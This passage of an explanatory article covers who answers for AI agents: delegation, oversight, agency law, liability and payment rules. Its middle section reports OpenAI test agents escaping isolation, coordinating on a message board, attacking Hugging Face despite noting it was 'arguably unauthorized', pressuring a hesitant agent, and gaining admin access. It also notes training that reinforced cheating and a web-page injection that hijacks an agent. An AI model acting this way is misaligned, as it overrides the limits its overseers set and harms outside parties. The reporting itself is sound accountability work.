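# Who answers for AI agents: the disputes over delegation, accountability, oversight and liability

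## AI agents, the parties around them, and the four questions

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions with limited direct supervision. Most current agents have a large language model at their core, the kind of program that powers chatbots. Other software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, an email account, a payment card or a company's code. The user states a goal, and the model chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or needs further input. Lawyers, companies and governments disagree about who should answer when an agent does something its user did not want or that harms somebody else.

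When a chatbot recommends a flight, the traveller checks the dates and decides whether to buy, so a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes. An agent with access to the traveller's card can pick the flight, enter the passenger's name and pay. If it picks the wrong date, the traveller has already paid for a booking that the airline may refuse to refund. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of the academic literature, gives a similar example in which a system that only generates text can draw up an itinerary, while an agentic one can also make the bookings and check them against the traveller's other plans.

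### Agency as a matter of degree

No definition of an agent is generally accepted. Raji and Bashir quote the definition from a January 2026 governance framework in which Singapore acknowledges the lack of consensus and lists common features, chiefly "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over multiple steps towards a user's goal. The AI company Anthropic needed a definition it could apply to millions of records, so its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages.

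In 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. It treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree along four dimensions, so it doesn't need a sharp line between agents and other systems.

The first is the complexity of the goal, meaning how hard a human would find it and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that correctly answers questions about law and programming ranks above one that can only sort the questions into those two subjects. Complexity of the environment covers the number of fields, people and outside tools involved and how long the system must operate. A program that plays every board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. A human customer-service worker can handle a request that nobody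 has made before, which a system that follows fixed rules usually cannot do. Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little human intervention. The white paper's example is a car that can drive itself in certain circumstances.

A system can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, pursued a hard goal in a very limited environment. Independent execution also depends on the app as well as the model. If a company uses the same model in two shopping apps, and only one asks the customer to confirm every purchase, that app is less agentic. Much of the argument over agents is therefore about settings that somebody chose, as well as what the model can do.

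Shavit and colleagues say that a highly agentic system need not be conscious, look or sound human, have a body or form aims of its own. They assume that humans set the goals. For example, a user might ask for help baking a good chocolate cake that evening, and the system would make nearly all the other choices as it worked out the ingredients, found sellers and arranged delivery.

### How long and how widely agents work unsupervised

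People often confuse two measures of duration. One is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task a model should complete with a given reliability, often 50%. Length here means the time a human expert would need. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much faster than that, so the horizon measures difficulty and is a poor guide to how long anyone leaves the agent alone.

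Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its agent for writing software, actually runs. The median turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which suggests that many of them were still watching.

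Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. These averages are reassuring, but they come from one developer's traffic, Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the data are almost a year old.

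Models' abilities have improved since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original series, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The gains are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

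Reports from inside AI organisations also show uneven performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) cites it in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* for the figure that agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Agents' weak judgement matters when they can spend money or access accounts, because they must judge whether an action falls within what the user meant, and no automatic check settles that.

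Even so, the use of agents has spread quickly. Raji and Bashir cite figures from the accounting firm KPMG showing that the share of organisations deploying agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 technology workers in 177 countries. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports from the survey that workplace use had risen sharply over the year, most organisations still limited what agents could do alone, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

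Some firms have since become more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, describes a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said their organisations let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may be partly because different people answered the two surveys.

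### The parties and what each can see and change

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties. The developer trains the underlying model, the deployer builds or runs the agent and offers it to users or staff, and the user gives the agent its task. The agent may also affect third parties, people who have no contract with the developer, deployer or user. Other parties include the websites and services on which the agent acts and sometimes a company that supplies the computing power.

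The white paper illustrates the roles with a scheduling assistant. OpenAI is the developer because it trained the model. It also runs the model and connects it to tools. A second company designs the app, supplies an email template and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. The two companies share the role of deployer. The user is a customer who opens the app and describes the meeting she wants. The person she invites is a third party, and the invitation travels through an email service that none of them owns.

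| Party | In the scheduling example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, which trained the model | Requests that reach the model, often without the rest of the task | The model's abilities and general behaviour |
| Deployer | The app company, with OpenAI for the infrastructure | The whole session, if it keeps records | Standing instructions, tools, and which actions need approval |
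| User | The customer | Her own request and whatever the app displays | The goal, the agent's access to her accounts, and whether to interrupt |
| Third party | The person she invites | The email, perhaps with no sign that a machine wrote it | Only the reply |
| Outside service | The email provider | Traffic from the customer's account | Its own conditions of use |

The developer of a model sees only part of what agents built on it do. Anthropic can follow a whole session in its own coding product, but it has no reliable way to link the separate requests that a customer's agent sends. When its model orders a financial trade through such an agent, the company cannot tell whether the trade is real or simulated. It may also be unaware that a person reviews the model's actions later in the process.

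Third parties often have the least information. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, points out that people do not always know they are dealing with an agent, and so may not know whom to complain to. Agents can also pass work to other agents with different developers and users, which increases the number of parties behind a single act.

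The roles do not fix anyone's share of responsibility in advance. Shavit and colleagues suggest that when an agent makes medical diagnoses, the user may bear more of the responsibility if the user is a hospital doctor, and the deployer may bear more if the agent is a consumer app that its maker advertises as a personal diagnostic tool.

### Delegation, oversight, accountability and liability

A second example from the white paper helps to separate four ideas that people mix up in everyday speech. A user who does not live in Japan tells an agent to buy what he needs to make a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have withheld his card from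 the agent, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the sale.

Delegation means giving another the authority to act in one's place, within limits. In the cheesecake case, the issue is whether permission to buy supplies covers a plane ticket. The law of agency, which has long dealt with people who act for others, calls the person they act for the principal. The word "agent" can mislead, since what engineers call an AI agent is not automatically an agent in law.

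Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, correct and stop a system. The user delegated when he gave the agent its task and his card. Whether he had oversight depends on what the app showed him afterwards and whether he could still cancel. How much a person delegates does not determine how closely they oversee the agent.

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. That someone may be a court, an employer, a regulator or a professional body, and the consequence may be a reprimand or the loss of a licence.

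Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Interface explains that under negligence, a party is liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, it must pay even if it was careful.

Accountability and liability can fall on different people, and neither always follows blame. Suppose a software fault causes a self-driving car in Britain to injure a pedestrian. Under the British scheme that Interface describes, the insurer compensates the victim promptly and may then recover the money from the party best placed to have prevented the harm. The insurer is liable at first, though nobody thinks it did anything wrong. The engineer who approved the software is accountable to her employer and may have to explain her decision, or even lose her job over it, but she doesn't owe the pedestrian anything.

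### The four questions and the people who dispute them

Each of the four ideas gives rise to a question that remains in dispute.

1. What authority can a person hand to an AI agent, and when does the agent's act bind that person?
2. Who must answer for what an agent does when several parties shaped its behaviour and none of them chose the outcome?
3. What must people be able to understand, correct and stop before their oversight is worth the name?
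4. Who pays when an agent causes harm, and should it matter whether anyone was careless?

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have a stake in all four questions, since they set the general behaviour of the models and may face claims when it goes wrong. They also help set the norms. Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, hoping that developers, deployers and users would agree on a common baseline. Deployers, which range from small app makers to banks and hospitals, worry about the terms on which they buy models and about paying for faults they could neither see nor fix. Users want agents that save them work without committing them to things they never asked for. Website operators have to decide whether to let agents in.

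Legislators decide whether to write new rules for agents. In the meantime, regulators and courts have to apply existing contract, product and negligence law. Insurers price the risk and may have to pay first, as in the British scheme for cars. Civil society includes consumer and rights groups, research bodies and independent evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, worked with Interface on its brief. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026.

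## The 2026 testing incidents and California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents were not working for a customer, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone. In November, California sued OpenAI, asking a court to hold the developer accountable for acts that no person chose. The facts are better known than in most disputes about agents because both OpenAI and outside researchers published detailed accounts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a 37-page technical report in August and that the researchers published 91 pages of their own the same day.

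### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can break into software. In each exercise, an agent attacks a practice target and retrieves hidden data, called a flag, to prove that it got in. OpenAI wanted to find the limit of its models' abilities, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

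Many of the exercises were too hard or broken. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models, and that the agents rarely gave up even when an exercise looked impossible. Some agents found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and 93% of the exercises they discussed there during the incident were among those 198.

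Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent organised others by sending them hundreds of assignments, and they often delegated parts of the work. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face.

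Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a shortcut that produced the flags, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag not obtained by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

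Some agents noted in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," then went back to looking for a solution. When a second agent hesitated to harm real systems, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Such notes from a human employee would be strong evidence of a guilty mind. It is less clear how to interpret them in a language model, but they make it harder to argue that the agents mistook Hugging Face for a practice target.

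Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. The transcripts were so long that they relied on AI agents to read much of the material, and they warned that these agents were often unreliable. The counts of agents and messages are more certain than the finding about motive because they come largely from the board itself.

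### What Hugging Face and OpenAI said

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets.

The company had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its security staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so they had to use a model they could run themselves.

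OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented". A week later it added that the more capable model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. By August the company was calling the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world. By then it had restricted access to the prototype, delayed some training and begun spending more on monitoring agents during tests.

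Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also called for more openness.

OpenAI and California disagree about how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, after which its staff traced the activity to the Hugging Face break-in and notified Hugging Face. California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before OpenAI understood its part in it.

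OpenAI also had earlier warnings. According to its August account, an agent first left a note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage of the shared service. The security team closed one weakness and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. The tests then resumed. The managers who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the technical report as a record of several signs the company missed or failed to act on.

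### Similar incidents at OpenAI and its rivals

OpenAI found that the agents had used accounts on four online services besides Hugging Face during the incident. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. The company said none of this affected its customers' data.

An earlier incident, in May 2026, involved RubyGems, a public library of code for programmers. OpenAI did not report it under the European Union's AI rules, and it is disputed whether those rules apply to a model still being tested.

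Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, including one in which a Gemini model reached the systems of three companies. These disclosures suggest that the Hugging Face attack was not a freak event at one careless firm. But they are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a company that looks harder for such incidents, or defines them more broadly, will have more to disclose.

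### California's suit

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's plans to restructure. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". After the attack he opened a formal investigation, and his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for OpenAI in late September. Other states were also pressing the company, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15.

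California Attorney General Bonta filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others the state has yet to identify. It rests on two statutes. The Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 and following of the Business and Professions Code) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading advertising. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, broadly an activity that endangers or interferes with a considerable number of people.

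The nuisance claim lets the state base its case on risk to the public, not only on harm to Hugging Face, which is on good terms with OpenAI. Bonta argues that anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet is now at risk. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objects that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Hugging Face's struggle to analyse the attack is a small example of that burden. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that the state also fears agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. Because this fear concerns future danger, OpenAI can answer that it has changed its practices since July.

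California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the state, OpenAI knew that its models could find new security flaws and carry out attacks by themselves, and that they behaved unpredictably and sometimes deceived people to finish a task. It also alleges that OpenAI removed protections for the tests, ran them in an environment that the agents could escape, and ignored or missed signs that they had already escaped. Bonta attributes this conduct to a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

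As evidence, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is hard to interpret because some of the incidents may have been trivial. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that the company did not give him the details he needed to evaluate them. In late July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, but California now alleges similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign governments' health records.

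When OpenAI learned of each incident matters as much as how severe it was. An incident that OpenAI knew about in June is evidence that it should have expected trouble in July, whereas one that it discovered in September, while searching old records, shows only that the problem was widespread. OpenAI's review also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had then reinforced it. But OpenAI found this after the attack, using a monitoring tool that it had improved with lessons from the investigation, so California would have to show that a careful company would have looked sooner.

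The allegation of misleading statements needs less of this reconstruction. OpenAI had told the public that it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring. California says this was misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies. In its July statement, OpenAI still described the test environment as "highly isolated", weeks after its staff had seen an agent reach the internet from inside it. If a court finds that the earlier assurances similarly misled customers, the state could win on this claim even if nobody could have predicted the attack.

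According to its title, the complaint seeks abatement (an order to remove the danger), an injunction and civil penalties. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Barmann writes that the suit seeks monetary damages, but civil penalties punish a breach of the law and go to public funds instead of compensating the victim, as damages do.

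### Whether a shared hazard helps OpenAI

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

This reply mostly helps California on foreseeability, because if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it in its own tests. But an incident that a rival disclosed only after the attack is not evidence of what OpenAI knew when it restarted the exercises on 8 July.

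The reply is stronger on the question of whether OpenAI was careless. If several laboratories took comparable precautions and all lost control of agents, the fault might lie in the best methods available at the time rather than in how one company applied them. In negligence cases, courts generally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, though they can find a whole industry too lax. California's suit doesn't depend on negligence, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unfair may well ask how its rivals test. Other companies' troubles would still not explain why OpenAI kept testing after its own staff had seen the warning signs in May.

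OpenAI's better defence may be that the events were, in its word, "unprecedented", and that nobody had reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves and sustain an attack for days. But the legal test is usually whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact course of events. OpenAI isolated the agents because an agent built to break into software might do so outside the exercise, so the escape looks foreseeable on OpenAI's own evidence. The organised campaign that followed looks much less foreseeable. California has a good case, but it overstates that case by calling the events "entirely" foreseeable.

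The complaint about being singled out also applies to the remedy, because a court order that slowed testing only at OpenAI would leave its rivals free to continue. That is a reason to want general rules for all developers, but it is a weak defence for the company that a state sues first.

### A case without a customer, an order or a product

Most disputes about agents involve several parties who can blame one another, as in the example of the unwanted plane ticket to Japan. Here OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and gave them their task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. Hugging Face was a third party that never agreed to take part. Bonta could therefore name one company as responsible without having to divide the blame. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off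 the blame to machines."

OpenAI is right that no human directed the attack. Its engineers asked the agents to break into practice targets, which did not authorize the agents to break into Hugging Face's computers. Investigators in an ordinary hacking case look for the person who gave the order or typed the commands, but California's suit is about decisions people at OpenAI made earlier: which safeguards to remove, how closely to watch the agents and whether to resume after the outage.

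Florida's attorney general also alleged a public nuisance when suing OpenAI in June, but EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes a case about the sale and marketing of ChatGPT and harm to its users. The main model in the Hugging Face attack never reached a customer. The Pennsylvania announcement wrongly says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. That error could matter in court, because product liability law generally applies to things that a company has sold or supplied. California's two statutes let the state argue about OpenAI's conduct instead of a product.

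A judgment could therefore establish whether a state's existing law applies to what a developer does in its own laboratory, before it has anything to sell. A ruling from the trial court alone would not bind other courts, and a settlement would leave the legal question open.

The evidence disclosed in the case may be as useful as the verdict. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted descriptions of selected incidents. A court could order the company to produce more. METR wants independent investigators to find out which safeguards were active in such incidents and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Litigation could reveal some of this, though a trial might come too late to help engineers working on the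 next models.

Even if California wins on every claim, the case would not settle what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, because the state is suing for penalties and changes in conduct. A win would also do little to clarify who is responsible when a bank builds an agent on another company's model and the agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account.

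## Delegation: when an agent's act binds the person who sent it

A user who sends an AI agent shopping gives it an instruction, a way to pay and some freedom to choose. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the seller wants to keep the money and the user wants it back, so someone must decide whether the purchase binds the user. Some lawyers would apply the law of agency, as they would to an employee or a broker. Others say the software is only a tool, so whatever it does is the user's act. Raji and Bashir found both descriptions in the academic literature on governing agents.

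### How one person binds another

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarizes the American rules. An agency begins when a principal agrees that another person will act on her behalf and under her control, and that person accepts. The agent can then make contracts for her. If he orders ten chairs from a supplier and names her as the buyer, she owes the price, and he normally does not.

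The extent of this power depends mainly on actual authority. An agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what she has said and done. This often covers more than her exact words. An assistant told to book a hotel may pay the required deposit, even if nobody mentioned one.

Apparent authority protects people who deal with an agent. It exists when the principal's own conduct leads them to reasonably believe that the agent may act for her. A shop owner who gives someone the title of manager must pay for the ordinary stock he orders, even if she privately told him not to order any. But a stranger can't bind her just by claiming to work for her, because the belief has to come from something she did.

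A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She may do so in words or by conduct, such as keeping the goods. She has to know the important facts, and she must accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep the goods and reject the price.

In return, a human agent owes duties to the principal. The duty of loyalty requires him to act for her benefit and take no secret commission from the other side. The duty of care requires the competence and diligence normal for the work. He must also stay within his actual authority. The principal bears the risk of her agent's mistakes in her dealings with outsiders, but he must compensate her if he breaches any of these duties.

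### The view that software is only a tool

The Restatement leaves software out of this scheme. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions unexpectedly. A program therefore has no authority and owes no duties.

American legislation on electronic contracts starts from the same idea, although it uses the word "agent". The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing it. The official comment describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it.

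Section 14 provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms, and that an electronic agent and an individual can form one too. This removes an old doubt about whether a contract requires agreement between two human minds, but it doesn't settle who is bound. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person". The federal E-SIGN Act likewise protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

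Neither statute explains when an act that contradicts the user's instructions is still the user's act. The 1999 Act's drafters did acknowledge in their comment that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the definition if that happens.

### A $900 ticket on a $500 budget

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight for under $500, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for $900 in his name and with his card.

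If the agent were a human assistant, she would have had no actual authority to spend $900, because she knew the limit. The airline would almost certainly have a contract with the user anyway. If it knew that an assistant was booking, it could rely on apparent authority, since the user had supplied his card and the airline had no way to learn of the limit. If it thought it was dealing with the user himself, he would be an undisclosed principal, who can't escape a contract by relying on a private restriction that an outsider would not have expected.

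On the tool view, the order is the user's own as soon as the software submits it, and his $500 limit has no effect on the airline. He could argue that he made a mistake, but courts rarely release someone from a contract for a mistake on his side alone, unless the other party had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. An ordinary $900 fare would give the airline no reason to suspect a mistake. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act excuses some errors that individuals make when dealing with a company's software, but only if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. An airline's website normally displays the price and asks for confirmation, and here the agent confirmed.

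So on either view the user owes the airline $900. Both views also share the main exception, which would apply if the agent revealed the $500 limit while negotiating with the airline's software. An airline that then sold it a $900 ticket could not reasonably believe the user had authorised the purchase, and it would also have reason to know of the mistake.

The user's right to cancel depends on the fare conditions and on consumer rules, which apply regardless of how the law classifies the agent. The US Department of Transportation requires airlines to let customers either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours, provided they book at least a week before departure. If the airline offers cancellation, a user who checks the booking that evening can recover all $900, even on a non-refundable ticket. If he notices later and takes the flight, he can't demand the seat for $500.

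A human assistant who ignored the limit would owe the user for the resulting loss. That could be the full $900 if the user can't use the ticket, or less than $400 if he flies and no cheaper seat was available. An AI agent can't pay him, so he bears the loss himself unless he has a claim against the company that supplied the agent. The choice between agency law and the tool view therefore matters a good deal to the user and the supplier but little to the airline.

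He could have avoided the problem by setting the limit on the card instead of in the instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. In this scheme, ordinary access controls govern only the data, and the other permissions must be checked when the agent acts. Some banks already work this way. According to *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026), Scalable Capital in Germany lets customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but customers must approve each trade and the assistants can't withdraw money.

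### The same purchase under Indian law

Much of India's agency law is in the Indian Contract Act of 1872. An illustration to section 237 closely resembles the flight booking. An owner sends goods to an agent for sale and sets a minimum price, the agent sells for less to a buyer who doesn't know about the minimum, and the sale binds the owner. Section 228 helps principals when an agent mixes authorised and unauthorised purchases in one deal. If an agent sent to buy 500 sheep buys 500 sheep and 200 lambs for a single sum, the principal may reject the whole purchase. A user whose agent bought a flight and an unwanted hotel room as one package might try that argument, but it would fail if the user's own conduct had led the seller to think the agent could buy both.

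India's Information Technology Act of 2000 is more specific about software than the American statutes. Section 11 attributes an electronic record to a person if it came from an information system that he, or someone on his behalf, programmed to operate automatically. That wording fits a company that sets up its own ordering system, but it fits a consumer's AI agent less well, because the developer and the deployer programmed the agent long before the consumer typed his request, and mainly for themselves. A court could decide that his instruction and settings amount to programming, but that would stretch the word.

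### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's hiring software

The best-known ruling on who is responsible for what an AI system says comes from a small Canadian case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to another page of the website, which said that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a refund of the difference, which Air Canada refused.

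In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

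Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the dispute. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case is also narrower than many accounts suggest. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract for the airline, and it never had to consider an agent that works for the customer.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in northern California applied agency law directly to a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. American employment statutes mostly regulate employers, but they define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday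 the task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program, which takes no part in the decision. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency.

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday denies discriminating. Neither order decided whether it discriminated or whether it was the employers' agent, so the rulings show only that the theory is strong enough to argue. The theory still matters for AI agents because under it the legal agent is the company that supplies the software, and a company can owe duties and pay damages.

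### Payment rules for an agent's purchases

The user with the $900 ticket may go to his bank instead of the airline. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts, generally to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

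The definition has an exception that matters for AI agents. It excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the card or login to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies the exception even when the person exceeds the consumer's instructions. If a woman lends her brother a debit card to buy $20 of groceries and he spends $200, she bears the loss.

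The user is in much the same position. On the tool view, he started the transfer himself. If the company that runs the agent started it, he had given that company his card. He also benefited, because he received a ticket. Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability when someone uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". This brings agency law into the card rules, and a cardholder who gave an agent his card number will usually have made it appear authorized.

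The banking industry nevertheless worries that these rules could leave either banks or consumers to bear the losses from agents' mistakes. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' transaction errors. Evotek's *AI Shopping Bots* summarises a white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which says that the limits on consumers' losses may not cover an agent's mistakes. The wording of Regulation E favours the banks when the mistake is an honest one, but a bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, so it spends money even on disputes it wins.

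The case is harder when a thief hijacks the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page that cause a visiting agent to send him money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view in 2021 that a consumer who is tricked into revealing her login has not given it to the thief in the sense of the exception. By analogy, she should keep her protection when a thief tricks her agent. The bank could reply that the thief never had the login, and that the case is more like a swindler persuading her to send the money herself, which Regulation E generally doesn't cover. The consumer's argument seems better where the agent acted against her instructions, but the text of the rule doesn't settle the question.

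Sellers' own agents raise fewer of these difficulties. American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce* reports that adding another party to a payment complicates decades-old liability models. An executive quoted in the article expects autonomous purchases to appear first on merchants' websites, through the merchants' own agents. If such an agent misstates a price, a customer can make the same argument Moffatt made.

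### Contract terms that put the loss on customers

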